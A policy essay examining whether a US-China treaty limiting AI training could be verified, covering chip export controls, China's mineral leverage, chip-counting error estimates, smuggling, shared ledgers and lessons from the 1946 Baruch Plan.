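China can withhold goods too. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. It put controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, during the trade war over President Trump's tariffs, and widened them in October, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

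China's position in some of these materials is stronger than TSMC's in advanced chips. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony. The article reports that the mineral controls helped pressure Washington to back down in 2025. China suspended the ban for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October.

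The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026. On 16 November, Washington announced its new rule on remote access to AI chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. The separate pause on additional rare earth controls runs until 10 January, when the trade truce also expires.

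The ban is therefore on hold, but much of the system around it still operates. Exporters still need Chinese licences, and China still prohibits exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ministry suspended only the second clause of its 2024 notice, which contains the mineral ban and requires stricter checks on who buys graphite and how they use it. A two-month extension lets Beijing bring the ban back soon if Washington tightens its controls again.

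If the United States threatened to cut off chips unless China admitted inspectors, China could respond by cutting off gallium and rare earths, which weakens the threat. The United States could eventually find other suppliers, and China could eventually make better chips, but both would suffer in the meantime. In 2025, the two governments ended a similar confrontation by agreeing to trade again, and neither gained a right to inspect the other.

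In principle, China's minerals could help make inspection mutual. China cannot use chip exports to demand access to American data centres, but it could offer a secure supply of rare earths in exchange, as the United States could offer chips for access to Chinese ones. Neither government seems to have proposed this, and both have so far used the minerals to bargain over tariffs and chips. Each side's access would also depend on a trade truce that the two leaders extended by only two months in September 2026.

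### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet in Miami in December. Their talks produced three commitments on AI.

In September, they agreed to set up a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert.

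The United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks about AI, starting in November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After Shenzhen, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. In its own account, China promised greater cooperation on AI, NDTV reports.

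None of these commitments, as officials and news reports have described them, includes verification measures such as inspectors, declared data centres or monitoring devices. A government that wants to hide an incident can choose not to use the channel, although the other government may find out if the incident damages its own networks. The military commitment would be even harder to check, because an attack that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that software launched on its own, and counting AI chips would not help to tell them apart.

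The incident channel could still be a useful start. If Beijing and Washington made their AI companies report serious incidents, each government would know more about what its own developers were doing. Each would also need similar reporting rules to declare data centres under a treaty. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations could support.

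Trump has also shown little interest in giving China access. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was at least a year ahead, and that a country in the lead does not open its work to others. He seems to have been talking about sharing technology rather than admitting inspectors under a treaty. Methods that hide a model's code and weights are meant to allow inspection without sharing technology. But a president worried about losing a lead would probably also object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

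A mutual treaty needs American as well as Chinese consent, and the United States cannot use chips to secure its own. If it wants to inspect Chinese data centres while keeping its own closed to inspectors, it has to offer China enough chips to make up for the one-sided access.

### Chips in exchange for monitoring

MIRI's draft treaty contains the most explicit version of this bargain. Under Article VI, members may sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members. Sales between members carry a presumption of approval because inspectors would monitor the chips after delivery. The article's notes, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describe the right to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. The offer therefore includes a threat that other states will act against a country that builds up its own chip industry outside the treaty.

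Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor how they used it. According to the notes, members could also deny non-members access to rented chips, and even to AI models, if necessary. If monitoring chip production proved impossible, the treaty could ban new AI chips, but people would then lose whatever benefits those chips might have brought.

The promise of chips would probably attract a country that wants AI chips and cannot make them. It suits China less well because China has a chip industry, and other states could not easily threaten a nuclear power into giving it up. A treaty without China would also lack its most important member. Like the trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the promise of chips is more useful for bringing in other countries once the United States and China have agreed.

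The choice facing Beijing can be set out as a rough inequality. China has reason to accept inspection in exchange for chips if

*(B − D) + R > I*

where *B* is the value of the American chips beyond what China could make, rent or smuggle, *D* the cost of depending on a supplier that may stop selling, *R* the value of being able to inspect the United States, and *I* the cost of being inspected, including lost secrets. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the inequality helps to explain the evidence.

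For the end-use checks, *R* was zero because Chinese officials got no access in return, but *I* was small and the American goods at stake were valuable. *I* was also fairly small for the H200, yet Beijing restricted imports, apparently because it judged that beyond a limited number of chips, the danger of dependence outweighed the benefit. Under a treaty, *I* would be far larger, because inspectors would want to see Chinese-made chips and possibly military sites.

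Washington could raise *B* by offering newer chips. In October 2026, an unofficial seller in China was asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, over three times the price of an H200 server. Chipmaking equipment would probably be worth even more to Beijing, since it would let China make good chips of its own. But *If Anyone Builds It* recommends the most caution with this equipment. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, so a country that bought chips and then left the treaty would gradually lose its advantage, while one that bought the equipment could keep making chips for many years after leaving. The article therefore does not presume approval for sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members.

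Lowering *D* would require Washington to convince Beijing that chip supplies would continue, and Washington's record is poor. It barred the H200, then allowed it in December 2025. It announced new limits on remote access days before the Shenzhen summit. Before the new Congress took office in January 2027, William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, said in a syndicated article published by NDTV that Democrats were also signalling they would push for strict chip controls. A treaty could promise a fixed supply, or China could build up a stock of chips before admitting inspectors. But the stock would reduce what China stood to lose if it later expelled the inspectors.

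Chatham House doubts chips' value as a bargaining tool for other reasons. It argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations treated advanced chips as a prize to restrict or trade, while smuggling grew and developers found ways to do more with less hardware. Both trends reduce *B* in the inequality. Chatham House would instead combine controls such as limits on training compute, restrictions on what people can ask of advanced models, and checks on who uses them through the cloud.

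That is a fair criticism of a policy that relies on chips alone to slow China down, but it is less convincing as evidence that the chips have lost their value. Chinese companies were paying three times as much for H200 servers as a year earlier, so smuggling and better algorithms had evidently not satisfied their demand. The larger problem for a bargain over inspection is that these prices measure what the chips are worth to companies, while the government makes the decision and also cares about independence and secrecy.

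*R*, the value to Beijing of inspecting American compute, may matter more than the chips. If Beijing feared that an American developer was about to build something dangerous, it might accept inspectors in China in exchange for sending its own to the United States. Washington would then not need to sell it any H200s. If *R* was nearly large enough on its own, an offer of chips might be enough to secure China's consent. If Washington refused to admit Chinese inspectors, *R* would be zero, and China's consent would depend entirely on the offer of chips.

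A smaller bargain may be possible outside the mainland. If Chinese companies have to keep most of their licensed H200s abroad, the United States can require inspection access to the data centres that house them, if the operator and the host country consent. American officials might learn a good deal about Chinese AI development this way without asking Beijing. But Chinese developers would know which data centres were under inspection, and could keep their most sensitive training runs on Chinese chips at home.

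## How concentrated production helps to find undeclared chips

Inspection needs Beijing's consent, but concentrated production arguably limits how much Beijing could hide. If nearly all of China's AI chips came from companies that report to Washington, American officials would know roughly how many chips China had before any inspector arrived, so a declaration that left out half of them would be obviously false. Officials would still have that estimate if Beijing later sent the inspectors home.

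This is the main reply to the objection from consent. It is right in principle, but its practical value depends on how accurately anyone can count chips.

### Counting what is missing

Inspectors don't have to find hidden chips to estimate how many there are. They can add up all the chips that entered a country's stock and subtract the ones they can account for:

*undeclared = domestic output + recorded imports + smuggled imports − declared − retired − re-exported*

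"Declared" chips are those the country has reported and inspectors have confirmed, and "retired" chips are those their owners have scrapped. Every term is in H100-equivalents. The count has to go back several years. Epoch AI starts its count of Nvidia's chips in 2022 and thinks this captures a very large majority of the existing stock.

Even the terms that look simple are easy to get wrong. The United States had licensed nearly 900,000 chips for export to China by May 2026, but few had reached the mainland by that autumn. An analyst who counted the licences as imports would have wrongly accused China of hiding several hundred thousand chips. Retirement can cause the opposite mistake. If operators report scrapping 200,000 chips and nobody watches the destruction, the country could have up to 200,000 more undeclared chips than the balance suggests.

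Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a small real example of this kind of subtraction. According to press reports, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed the equivalent of only about 86,000. Subtraction gives the size of the gap, about 50,000 processors, but not their location. Nobody has publicly established where they are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Authorities investigated Megaspeed for more than two years before Washington blacklisted it in November 2026.

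### How the errors combine

The following example uses invented figures, but the size of the stock is realistic. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Suppose that a country has 2,000,000 H100-equivalents. Foreign companies' sales records are accurate to within 1 per cent, while outsiders can estimate the country's own production only to within 30 per cent. These are standard errors, so the truth lies within that distance of the estimate about two times in three. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

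*total error = √(foreign error² + domestic error²)*

| Invented example | 90% of chips are foreign | 40% of chips are foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | 1,800,000 | 800,000 |
| Error at 1% | 18,000 | 8,000 |
| Domestic chips | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Error at 30% | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| Total error | about 63,000 | about 360,000 |
| What that many chips could perform in 100 days | about 2 × 10^26 operations | about 1.2 × 10^27 operations |

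The last row assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and that developers achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Because the formula squares the errors, the larger one accounts for most of the total. When only 40 per cent of the chips are foreign, perfect sales records would reduce the total error by fewer than 100 chips.

Concentrated foreign supply therefore makes the count almost six times as accurate in this example. Whether that is enough depends on the treaty's limit. If the limit were 10^27 operations, 63,000 hidden chips would need about 15 months to exceed it, while 360,000 could do so in less than three months. Under the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft, 290 chips are enough for a forbidden run in 100 days. The count would then have to be accurate to about one chip in 7,000, and it is far less accurate than that in both cases.

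The example also somewhat understates the inspectors' uncertainty. To be about 95 per cent sure, they would need to allow for twice the standard error, or roughly 125,000 and 720,000 chips. If both estimates were wrong in the same direction, their errors would add, and the standard error of 63,000 would become 78,000.

China seems to be moving away from the case in which 90 per cent of the chips are foreign. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei now supplies more of the country's AI computing power than Nvidia does, measured by the chips' rated speed.

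### Adding smuggled chips

The example leaves out smuggling. Smuggled chips come from the same few factories as other Nvidia chips, so the manufacturers' records still show the right number of chips made, but they list the smuggled ones in the wrong country.

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's later estimate, which also covers 2025, is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

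Epoch AI makes its estimate in two ways. From the export side, it adds up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounts the total for false or exaggerated claims and scales it up for undetected cases. This gives a median of about 530,000. From the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers on the unofficial market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of about 700,000.

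The two estimates roughly agree, which is encouraging, but they are not entirely independent, because some cases appear in both. The export-side figure also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's median estimate of that share is 25 per cent, influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. A share of 10 per cent implies a total eight times as large as a share of 80 per cent does.

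A newer estimate, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, is higher. In late 2026 the firm said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. SemiAnalysis didn't publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware divided the power by each chip's power rating and got about 2.1 million if they were all H200s, or 1.5 million if they were all B200s, a newer chip that counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of each server, it corresponds to only about 1.2 million H200s. The total could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 million to nearly 4 million H100-equivalents, and it probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

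The width of Epoch AI's interval corresponds to a standard error of about 400,000 chips. Including this in the worked example raises the total error to about 405,000 chips when 90 per cent of the recorded stock is foreign, and 540,000 when 40 per cent is, so concentration reduces the uncertainty by only a quarter. The real benefit may be smaller, because a country that depends on foreign chips has more reason to smuggle them.

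Because few manufacturers make the chips, inspectors could in principle estimate smuggling into a country by taking the total number produced and subtracting the chips found in every other country. But the 660,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled are only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a total of some 22 million. An error of 1 per cent in counting the rest of the world would be more than 200,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore need accurate counts from data centres in dozens of countries to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into one.

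The balance leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because they would appear in the host country's declaration. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds them to the chips inside China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A treaty would have to cover the host countries or include some other way to monitor the use of rented chips.

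### How sales records go wrong

Recent smuggling cases show how a correct sales record can become useless after delivery. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they will use them, and to accept in-person inspections. But local salespeople, who have an interest in the sale, often do these inspections, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers.

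In one American case, prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. To fool inspectors, they allegedly loosened the labels on real servers with a hairdryer and stuck the labels onto dummies. In a Taiwanese case, suspects allegedly declared that servers bound for China were going to Japan. Taiwanese authorities believe that 74 of the 130 servers reached China.

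If these allegations are true, the 1 per cent error in the worked example is plausible for a count of the chips that left the factories but much too small for an estimate of where they are now.

Comparing two countries' trade records can expose some false ones. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. By contrast, C4ADS could trace only 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, and considers this almost certainly an undercount.

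In the Malaysian case, the Chinese customs figures were more revealing. Beijing has had little reason to hide them so far, because Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips under American export controls. A government breaking a treaty could stop publishing its customs data or falsify them.

### Estimating what Chinese factories make

For chips made in China, outsiders have to reconstruct production from the manufacturing steps:

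*chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip*

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the yield is the share of dies that work. Yield is usually the factory's secret, and it is hard to guess because it falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects are spread evenly,

*yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)*

Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip in 2026, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard wafer fits roughly 140 such dies. Epoch AI's study of Huawei uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, about 35 per cent of the Ascend's dies would work, so 10,000 wafers would produce about 250,000 Ascends before any packaging losses.

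Suppose the analyst has misjudged the phone chip's yield by ten percentage points. If the yield is really 60 per cent, the same wafers produce only about 160,000 Ascends, and if it is 80 per cent, they produce about 370,000. The 30 per cent error in the worked example is therefore not especially pessimistic, even for an analyst who knows the exact number of wafers. In practice outsiders have to estimate the number of wafers too, because Chinese factories also make phone chips on their advanced production lines.

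The supply of memory sets a second limit on how many chips Chinese factories can assemble, whatever the yield of the processor dies, because each finished chip needs a certain amount. Before American controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. That is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips. Because so much of the memory came from one foreign company, Samsung's sales records would help outsiders establish this limit, even though the chips are assembled in China.

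Epoch AI bases its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output on memory. It expects about 430,000 chips to use stockpiled or earlier smuggled memory, 240,000 to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 to use newly smuggled memory. Another 750,000 probably use slower, more ordinary memory. Epoch AI infers this partly from an apparent photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be high-bandwidth.

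Tracking only high-bandwidth memory would thus miss half of Huawei's chips. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests recognizing AI chips by their large amounts of this memory, among other features, though it warns that designs will change. Epoch AI also expects the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2026. After that, outsiders will depend more on estimates of smuggling and of production at CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggled memory on unusual increases in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the estimate highly speculative.

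Imported machines set a third limit. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy EUV machines, so it has to expose its finest patterns several times on older ones. This slows production, and an analyst who knows how many machines SMIC has can estimate the most wafers it could process. Some toolmakers disclose more than others. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for bonding dies together, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter, while its Austrian competitor EV Group publishes no accounts. Many bonding tools also need no American licence, so there are no licence applications that would show their sale. Chinese companies are also developing their own machines, which foreign records will not cover.

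### What inspectors inside a factory would add

*If Anyone Builds It* proposes monitoring that starts with the production of high-bandwidth memory and processor dies and continues through packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could then check the records from one step against those from another. If a factory made 100,000 working dies but the packaging plant received only 90,000, someone would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could also measure the yield directly and record each finished chip before it left.

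In the worked example, if factory inspectors reduce the error on domestic production from 30 to 5 per cent, the total error in the country that makes 60 per cent of its own chips falls from 360,000 to about 61,000. This is slightly less than the error in the country that buys 90 per cent of its chips from abroad but admits no inspectors. If inspectors could reduce the domestic error to 1 per cent, the total would be about 14,000. Smuggling would add to the total in each case.

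Smuggling aside, inspectors' access to factories can make up for the loss of concentrated production abroad. Concentration inside China would also help them, because a few large factories are easier to watch than many small ones. Who owns the factories matters a great deal for denying China chips, but for counting chips it matters less than how many factories there are and whether inspectors can enter them.

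Factory inspection has gaps. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction of rejected dies, or a factory could label good ones as defective and package them elsewhere. They also couldn't count chips made before they arrived. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that whistleblowers and interviews could help to check claims about chip production, and factory workers might remember how many wafers a line had processed. Even under a ban on all new AI chips, inspectors would have to confirm that the factories had closed or were making only other products.

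Beijing would have another reason to refuse. The figures that inspectors need, such as yields and memory supply, would also show Washington where China's chip industry is weakest. Epoch AI's outside estimates already identify memory as the main bottleneck in 2026, and American officials with precise figures from inside CXMT could target export controls better. Before admitting inspectors, China would probably want Washington to suspend some of those controls, or at least promise not to use what the inspectors learned. Either concession would limit the United States' power to deny China chips.

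### Finding the sites

The balance gives the number of undeclared chips but not their location. If 20,000 H100s use 25 megawatts, 63,000 would use about 80 megawatts before cooling. That much power use would be difficult to hide in one building, but a government could divide the chips among 84 sites that each used about one megawatt.

Electricity data can still show that a record is implausible. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the Bangkok company that allegedly received Super Micro's servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space for them. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres operating. American officials say that the company didn't have the space and that Nvidia should have noticed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans to grow in a friendly country are no reason for suspicion.

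Searching for data centres from outside is a less useful way to complete the count. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the published figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is hard to obtain. Of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence are the most likely to trace an unexplained shortfall to a particular building.

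### Records that only one side can trust

Almost all the foreign records in the balance belong to companies in the United States or allied countries. These records help Washington count Chinese chips, but to count American chips, Beijing has to rely on statements by its rival's companies. BIS can order Nvidia to report a sale, and China's Commerce Ministry cannot. Washington could also ask a company to leave a secret military order out of anything it showed to Chinese inspectors. An order of 5,000 chips would be less than 0.1% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026.

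Beijing could start from Epoch AI's public estimates of how many chips Nvidia has sold, which are based on the revenue Nvidia publishes every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, largely based on what Nvidia tells investors, and then uses estimated prices to work out the number of each. It compares the result with Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next by October 2025. Nvidia would risk serious legal trouble by misleading its investors, which gives Beijing some reason to trust the totals even if it doesn't trust Washington.

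But these are worldwide totals, so they don't show which data centres received the chips. They also omit chips that nobody sells, such as those that Google designs and uses in its own data centres. China's exports to the United States don't provide this information either. Gallium, for example, goes into too many products for its export figures to show how many AI chips American companies have.

The size of the American stock makes Beijing's task harder still. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. At that share, the United States has roughly 16 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents. An error of 1 per cent would be 160,000 chips. To keep its uncertainty to 63,000 chips, Beijing would have to count the American stock to within 0.4 per cent. A treaty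 that required the same percentage accuracy from both governments would let the United States hide far more chips than China.

### Shared ledgers and joint monitoring

The two governments could reduce this imbalance with a shared ledger. Every AI chip would get an entry when it left the packaging plant, giving its serial number, model and first buyer. To protect commercial secrets, the manufacturer could submit a cryptographic commitment to each entry and reveal the contents only when an inspector asked. Both governments would keep a copy of the ledger, so nobody could change an entry later without being detected.

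A manufacturer could still leave a chip out of the ledger, so inspectors would have to check it in both directions, as auditors do with a warehouse. Choosing random entries and asking to see the chips would expose diversion. Choosing random chips in data centres and looking for their entries would expose unrecorded production, but only in buildings the inspectors know about. Anyone can move a label, as the alleged hairdryer trick shows, so each entry needs to refer to something inside the chip, such as a secret key or small differences in its hardware.

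A ledger therefore has to be complete from the start, so someone both governments trust must watch the factories. American inspectors would go to SMIC and CXMT, and Chinese inspectors would go to TSMC's plants in Taiwan and Arizona and to the memory factories in South Korea. The United States could not grant all of that access itself. South Korea would have to agree, and so would Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan's government would be reluctant to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories, and TSMC would worry about its manufacturing secrets.

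Several changes could make this easier to accept. Inspectors could stay in the packaging plants, where they would learn less about how TSMC makes its transistors. They could come from third countries, or the two governments could install simple counting devices that both had examined, similar to those Baker and colleagues propose for data centres. None of these changes would give Beijing the independent view of American supply that Washington already has of China's imports, but Beijing would no longer have to rely on Nvidia's own figure for the total.

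Smuggled chips need a different remedy, because they left the factory long ago. China could require their owners to register them. The owners would have little to fear from Chinese law, but they might expect the United States to blacklist them once it saw the register. A treaty could therefore offer an amnesty for chips registered by a certain date. This would address the largest error in the balance, though the United States would have to forgive smuggling it has spent years trying to stop. Legal sales would help too. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI, although China soon restricted H20 imports.

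Joint monitoring would cover only new chips at first. As owners replaced their old chips, the ledger would come to include most chips in use. Replacement usually takes a few years, but it could take longer because old H100s are still in demand. Until then, a government could use unregistered chips for a forbidden run.

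## Whether there was ever a period in which verification was possible

Factory counts and shared ledgers work only if both governments admit inspectors while the technical methods are still good enough. According to the closing-window argument, governments can verify a treaty while chip production is concentrated, and this period is ending. The argument covers only when the methods would work, not when both governments would admit inspectors.

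The strongest version of the consent objection is that verification was never possible, because neither government was ever willing to open its data centres to the other.

### Two conditions at the same time

Verification needs technical means good enough to detect a violation, and it needs both governments to consent to the inspections that those means require. The window consists of the years in which all of this holds:

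*window = M ∩ C(US) ∩ C(China)*

Here *M* is the set of years in which the means of verification are good enough, each *C* is the set of years in which that government would consent, and ∩ gives the years they share. The invented dates below show how the window can be empty, in the past, in the present or in the future.

| Window | Means are good enough | Both governments would consent | Years in which both hold |
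|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2022–2030 | from 2034 | none |
| Past | 2018–2025 | 2020–2023 | 2020–2023 |
| Present | 2024–2032 | 2026–2029 | 2026–2029 |
| Still to come | from 2030 | from 2028 | from 2030 |

Supporters of the closing-window argument could be right that chips are easiest to count before 2030, and the window could still be empty.

Concentrated chip production doesn't guarantee the means of verification either. If chip counts were reliable only until 2028 and the devices for checking what the chips computed weren't ready until 2030, even two willing governments would never have sufficient means. But if chipmaking spread to China, inspectors could still count the chips made there if China let them into its factories. The spread of chipmaking would then make verification impossible only if China refused to admit inspectors, or if too many uncounted chips had accumulated before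 they arrived.

Consent is also a matter of degree, and the end-use checks China has allowed fall far short of what a treaty would require. A stricter limit on training makes both conditions harder to meet, so there could be a period when a limit of 10^27 operations is verifiable but no such period for the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft.

### What supply leverage does to consent

Control of chip supply may also change how willing each government is to be inspected. In the most hopeful account, the supplier can offer chips in exchange for inspection. The experience of nuclear suppliers, the Gulf chip deals and the end-use checks in China all give this account some support, mainly where the buyer had no good alternative or the inspection was limited. If the account is right, China should accept more inspection when Washington offers it better chips.

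Another account is that leverage leads to suspicion and self-reliance. Beijing's accusations about back doors in the H20 and its limits on H200 imports fit this account. Chatham House gives an older example, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023 that American export controls on 5G technology should have prevented. The article treats such cases as a normal market response to controls and doesn't discuss inspection, but a country that has learned to do without a supplier has less reason to admit the supplier's inspectors.

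These two accounts can both be true, because a threat to a company's supplies can produce a visit within weeks, while building a rival chip industry takes years. A supplier that wants lasting inspection rights would therefore do better to ask for them early than to use its leverage on a series of smaller demands.

Leverage may also make the leading country less willing to agree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* grants that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security for model weights preserve the American lead. Washington could then control frontier AI through domestic regulation, "at least in the short term". Its choice can be written as a rough inequality. Washington has reason to accept a mutual treaty if

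*T − I > N*

where *T* is the value to it of a verified limit on both countries, *I* the cost of admitting Chinese inspectors, and *N* the value of carrying on without a treaty. Successful denial raises *N*. So does a mistaken belief that denial is succeeding, since officials can act only on their own estimate of how far behind China is.

Washington has the most to offer when its lead is large, but that is also when it has the least reason to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The years of greatest concentration could therefore be among the least likely to produce consent on both sides, which is a serious problem for the closing-window argument.

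### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to give them up under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI and calls it a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

The proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of American officials, scientists and businessmen completed that March. They thought inspection alone would not work, because a country needs nearly the same materials and plants for nuclear power as for bombs. Instead, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants across several countries, so that no country would have them all if the system broke down.

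Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed to the negotiations, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He left more of the industry to private companies and wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them.

The hardest question was the order of the steps. The Authority would begin with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union, and then take over plants in stages. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the safeguards were working, and Baruch gave no date. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and a committee would work out how to check compliance.

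Either order left one country exposed if the process collapsed halfway. After the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have known where the Soviet Union got its uranium. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its uranium resources and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both at once. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union had kept a large one.

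A chip treaty could run into the same problem. If China had to declare its chips and open its factories first, while the United States kept its export controls until a later stage, American officials could learn where Chinese production was weakest and then withdraw.

### Why Moscow refused

*The Baruch Plan*, Wu's 1972 study for the US Congress, reports that a scientific committee of the UN commission found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible. The committee did not consider whether governments would accept such control, and its Soviet member called the information it had used incomplete. Some of the optimism of the time was also mistaken. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not technically possible. The means of control were probably weaker than the committee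 thought, but the talks failed before anyone could test them.

Gromyko said in July 1946 that the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty. Moscow softened its public position that autumn. A Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. A few weeks later, in November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov.

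But the inspections that Moscow would accept were too weak to catch a serious violation. Wu reports that Moscow allowed only periodic visits to declared plants, opposed stationing inspectors permanently and offered almost nothing for finding undeclared plants. At the end of December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council.

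The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that Stalin, who was close to having his own bomb, would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty that might preserve the American advantage even briefly. Soviet officials also expected the United States to dominate any international authority, and inspectors might have found targets for an American attack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how AI researchers use this history, cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who similarly argue that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Other researchers in the review still want to revive the idea of an international authority, this time for AI.

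### How far the American monopoly explains the failure

The monopoly explains the American position fairly well. The US government considered no concessions on the Authority or on the stages, according to *International control*, a history from the US Energy Department's scientific information office (OSTI). American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. It tested one in 1949, three years after Baruch's speech. Wu argues that these estimates encouraged American officials to think they could get international control on their own terms.

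That confidence came partly from American officials' belief that the Soviet Union lacked enough high-grade uranium, and the United States was secretly trying to monopolize the world's deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many policymakers were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Faith in denying the Soviet Union uranium made the United States less willing to compromise and less interested in checking what its rival was doing. This is the best historical evidence that denial can look like a substitute for agreement.

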